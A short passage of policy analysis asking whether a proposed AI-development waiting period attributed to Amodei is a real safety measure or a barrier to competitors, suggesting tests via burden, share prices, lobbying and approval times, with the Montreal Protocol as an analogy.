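A rule meant to stop outsiders from undoing a slowdown is supposed to hold them back, so whether it hurts them matters less than whether its burden matches the danger. An exclusionary rule would weigh most on small or new developers, whatever their models could do, while a safety rule would weigh most on the developers with the most capable models. Amodei's waiting period should therefore burden Anthropic more than almost any other developer if it works as described.

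Share prices are another source of evidence. Anthropic recently went public, according to HotAir. If investors expected a rule to keep competitors out, Anthropic's shares should rise and competitors' shares should fall when the rule became more likely. This evidence would be imperfect, because Anthropic's shares might also rise if investors thought a disaster had become less likely, though competitors' shares should then rise too.

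Lobbying is easier to observe. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Researchers could also check whether the company keeps supporting a bill after Congress exempts small firms or gives the agency power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Once a law is in force, they could compare how long newcomers and incumbents wait for approval of similar models, and how often evaluators go to work for the companies they inspected.

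A rule can protect the public while enriching the companies that asked for it. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, came to support a phaseout and stood to profit from selling the substitutes. The treaty still cut the use of those chemicals almost to zero.
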